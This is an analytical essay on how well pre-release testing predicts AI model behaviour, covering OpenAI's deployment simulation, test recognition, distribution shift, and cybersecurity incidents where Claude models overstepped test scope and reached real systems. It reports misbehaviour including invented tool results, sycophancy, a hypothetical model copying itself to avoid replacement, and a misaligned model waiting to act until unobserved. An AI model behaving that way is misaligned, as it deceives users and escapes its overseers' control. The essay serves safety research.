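A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from deployment simulation with those from OpenAI's existing test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the hard prompts in 54%.

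Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13. The two methods differed in only five cases, three of which concerned extremist content. None of the models gave an extremist answer to the hard prompts, so that method predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Among the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. Deployment simulation seems better at detecting large changes, but the evidence comes from a few categories measured over three releases.

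### Predicting the rate

The method also predicts how common each behaviour will be. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
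| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of misstated tool results more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Across all the forecasts, though, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

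Over three releases and 20 categories, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always 50 or 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

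Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat that assumption. The results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. A few common behaviours largely determine the average, and without the fifth row of the table, it would favour deployment simulation.

Deployment simulation predicted the rate better than assuming no change did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which categories will have them. Splitting the categories this way also favours deployment simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large.

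Registering forecasts makes such problems easier to see. The researchers filed a first set before GPT-5.4 was released. They then improved their method and filed new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Later they found errors in the figures for both comparisons. Correcting these errors weakened the case for deployment simulation, and they say its advantage over the hard prompts (p = 0.047) is no longer confirmatory.

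### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic as a web search. The rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

There are two places where such an error can arise. People may talk to the new model differently from how they talked to the old one, or the replay may not reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4. The inputs were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the replay. In terms of rates,

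forecast / actual = (forecast / replay with the right inputs) × (replay with the right inputs / actual).

The first factor measures the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures the effect of an imperfect replica. With a perfect replica, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed inputs can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold miss, so the replica must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since removed, between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software behind ChatGPT. The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the replica was good.

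The forecast failed because the test conditions differed from those in use, so more samples would not have helped. If the replay had been faithful, 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases at the real rate. With GPT-5.1, by contrast, the behaviour went unnoticed because nobody was measuring it.

The automated audit is meant to find failures that existing tests don't measure. It succeeded in the reconstruction of the GPT-5.1 release, but that was a fairly easy case because the misaligned behaviour it found was the most common in the study. After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit always detects a kind that appears at least ten times, this result makes it unlikely that any new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. However, the only evidence for that assumption is the audit's success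 in the GPT-5.1 reconstruction.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs that let models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

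The model's private reasoning showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76% of cases in traditional tests of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

These are averages over mostly ordinary chats. Developers still rely on constructed scenarios to test situations in which a model could do serious harm. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic scored 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 as showing that awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour, but gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed.

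### Agents and outside evaluators

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read and change files, websites and databases. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

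The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers had repeatedly revised the simulator's instructions against the same judge, so a different judge might notice more.

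Outside evaluators often can't get the most informative evidence about a model because it relies on private conversations that only the developer can see, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying the WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to an auditor with no other data, but not reliable enough to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

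Like any test that uses a random sample, deployment simulation will probably miss very rare failures, such as one that occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate could still occur almost 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. Williams and colleagues suggest adding methods for estimating rare failures, but note that even these would miss a failure that depends on a new ability, such as using a new tool, that old conversations never required.

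### When the safest model in a test is not the safest in use

Tests also influence which model people choose. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied services that send each request to one of several models. Researchers usually compare such a service with the best single model, and one major benchmark uses the same test data to pick that model and to score it. Nobody running a real service could pick a model this way, because it requires knowing the results in advance.

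Bhatti and Vaddina compared how well safety tests predict a model's behaviour on categories of harmful request that the tests covered and on categories they didn't. They used published results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories, chose the model that was safest on one part of the requests, and scored it on the rest. When they divided the requests at random, the chosen model gave harmful answers up to 3 percentage points more often than the model that was safest on the second part. When the second part contained only categories absent from the first, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

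With all 44 models to choose from, at least one always gave no harmful answers in the new categories, but the model that had looked safest before gave them 11.3% of the time. The random division suggests that about 3 percentage points of that gap are luck, since the best of 44 models on a small set of requests will look better than it is. The effect was also uneven, and for pairs of models a single group of categories produced more than half of it.

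The paper shows that a ranking of models can change when the kinds of harmful request change. Testing more requests from the old categories would not solve this problem, because the new requests differ from the old ones. The paper is about a baseline for comparing services, so it doesn't show that safety tests in general fail under distribution shift.

### Two failures that OpenAI found after release

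OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 without having measured its sycophancy. By OpenAI's account, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users then also measured whether people liked the answers. People tend to rate flattering answers higher, so the sycophancy introduced in training was likely to improve the trial results too.

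A larger trial of the same kind would have given the same misleading result more precisely. Replaying real conversations would have produced many sycophantic answers, but someone would still have had to grade them for sycophancy or notice it in an audit. The 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked include reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, but not flattery in general.

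OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that breaks its rules.

A test made up of single messages, however many it contains, can't show whether a model handles harmful requests less safely as a conversation gets longer. An average over several turns can also hide such a decline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a headline figure of 88.9% for the share of harmful requests that its model refuses or redirects, averaged over turns and kinds of harm. A model whose rate fell steadily from 98% in the first turn to 80% in the tenth would have almost the same average.

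Deployment simulation includes long conversations as often as they occur, which is a clear advantage here. But it regenerates only one reply, and the old model wrote the earlier ones, so the test can't show whether the new model would have steered the conversation somewhere else. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though an average over all conversations might hide a problem that occurs only in the longest ones.

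The gap between test and use can be wider still for agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example, the test tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, mentions that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. A real agent in that position would see a mix of chat messages, an email about a software update and a list of files. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced, and it could do far more than answer yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that we don't yet know how well such answers predict what agents do.

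### Opportunities too dangerous to test

Better data, graders or simulations could narrow all of these gaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that one gap will always remain. We can't give an AI system a real chance to take control from people just to see what it would do, because a bad result would be the catastrophe that testing is meant to prevent. Training and testing therefore have to take place in safe conditions, and we have to hope that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects the distribution shift between the two to be large, since a much more capable system would have options that no weaker one had.

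A "saferous" model is safe only while a certain condition holds. This is a problem for testing when the condition is that there is no real opportunity for catastrophe, because that condition holds in every test.

The same could be said of countless other conditions, though, including the date. Anyone predicting the future has to assume that some untested difference won't matter. This condition is different because a model with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until it had a real opportunity to succeed. For a model without such goals, the opportunity may matter no more than the date. So the argument proves that tests alone can't rule out this kind of failure, but how likely the failure is depends on how often training produces models with hidden harmful goals.

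Testers could simulate the opportunity to cause harm. The results with simulated tools suggest that a simulation can be convincing for ordinary programming. An opportunity to cause a catastrophe is harder to simulate convincingly, because there is no real record to copy or to compare with the simulation, and a more extraordinary situation gives a model more evidence that it is being tested.

Making tests more realistic also makes them more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test, and its actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer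 allows internet access by default in such tests.

Tests sometimes give models access to real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. If the models believed the instructions, these cases show how they act when they think nothing real is at stake, and they may act differently when they think the stakes are real. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed one of the four cases. It then scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as serious.

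These incidents support Yudkowsky's claim that some behaviour can't be tested safely. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, goes further and says that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* includes his remark and also reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

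But the incidents also show that real harm comes in degrees. The damage was survivable, and it gave developers evidence about how models behave when they can reach real systems. If a fault shows up at every scale, as carelessness about the limits of a task does, each generation of models could reveal it in small incidents before becoming capable of large ones. Small incidents would not give this warning about a model that deliberately waits, because it would avoid them.

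Another reply is that predicting what a model would do with a dangerous opportunity matters less if tests show that it lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe. These tests are reliable only if the model isn't hiding its abilities, but nobody has to create the dangerous situation to run them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in all contexts. It bases this on experience with earlier models, the training process and an assessment of the models' behaviour. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from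 misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have led to the same conclusion for a dangerous model, the report's conclusion is weak evidence that these models are safe, just as a clean test result is weak evidence about a rare failure.

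The review was "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

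The judgement on misalignment is based mainly on what the models could not do, so it goes out of date as models improve, and evaluators have to repeat the work for each stronger one. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days for this work before a release, down from weeks.
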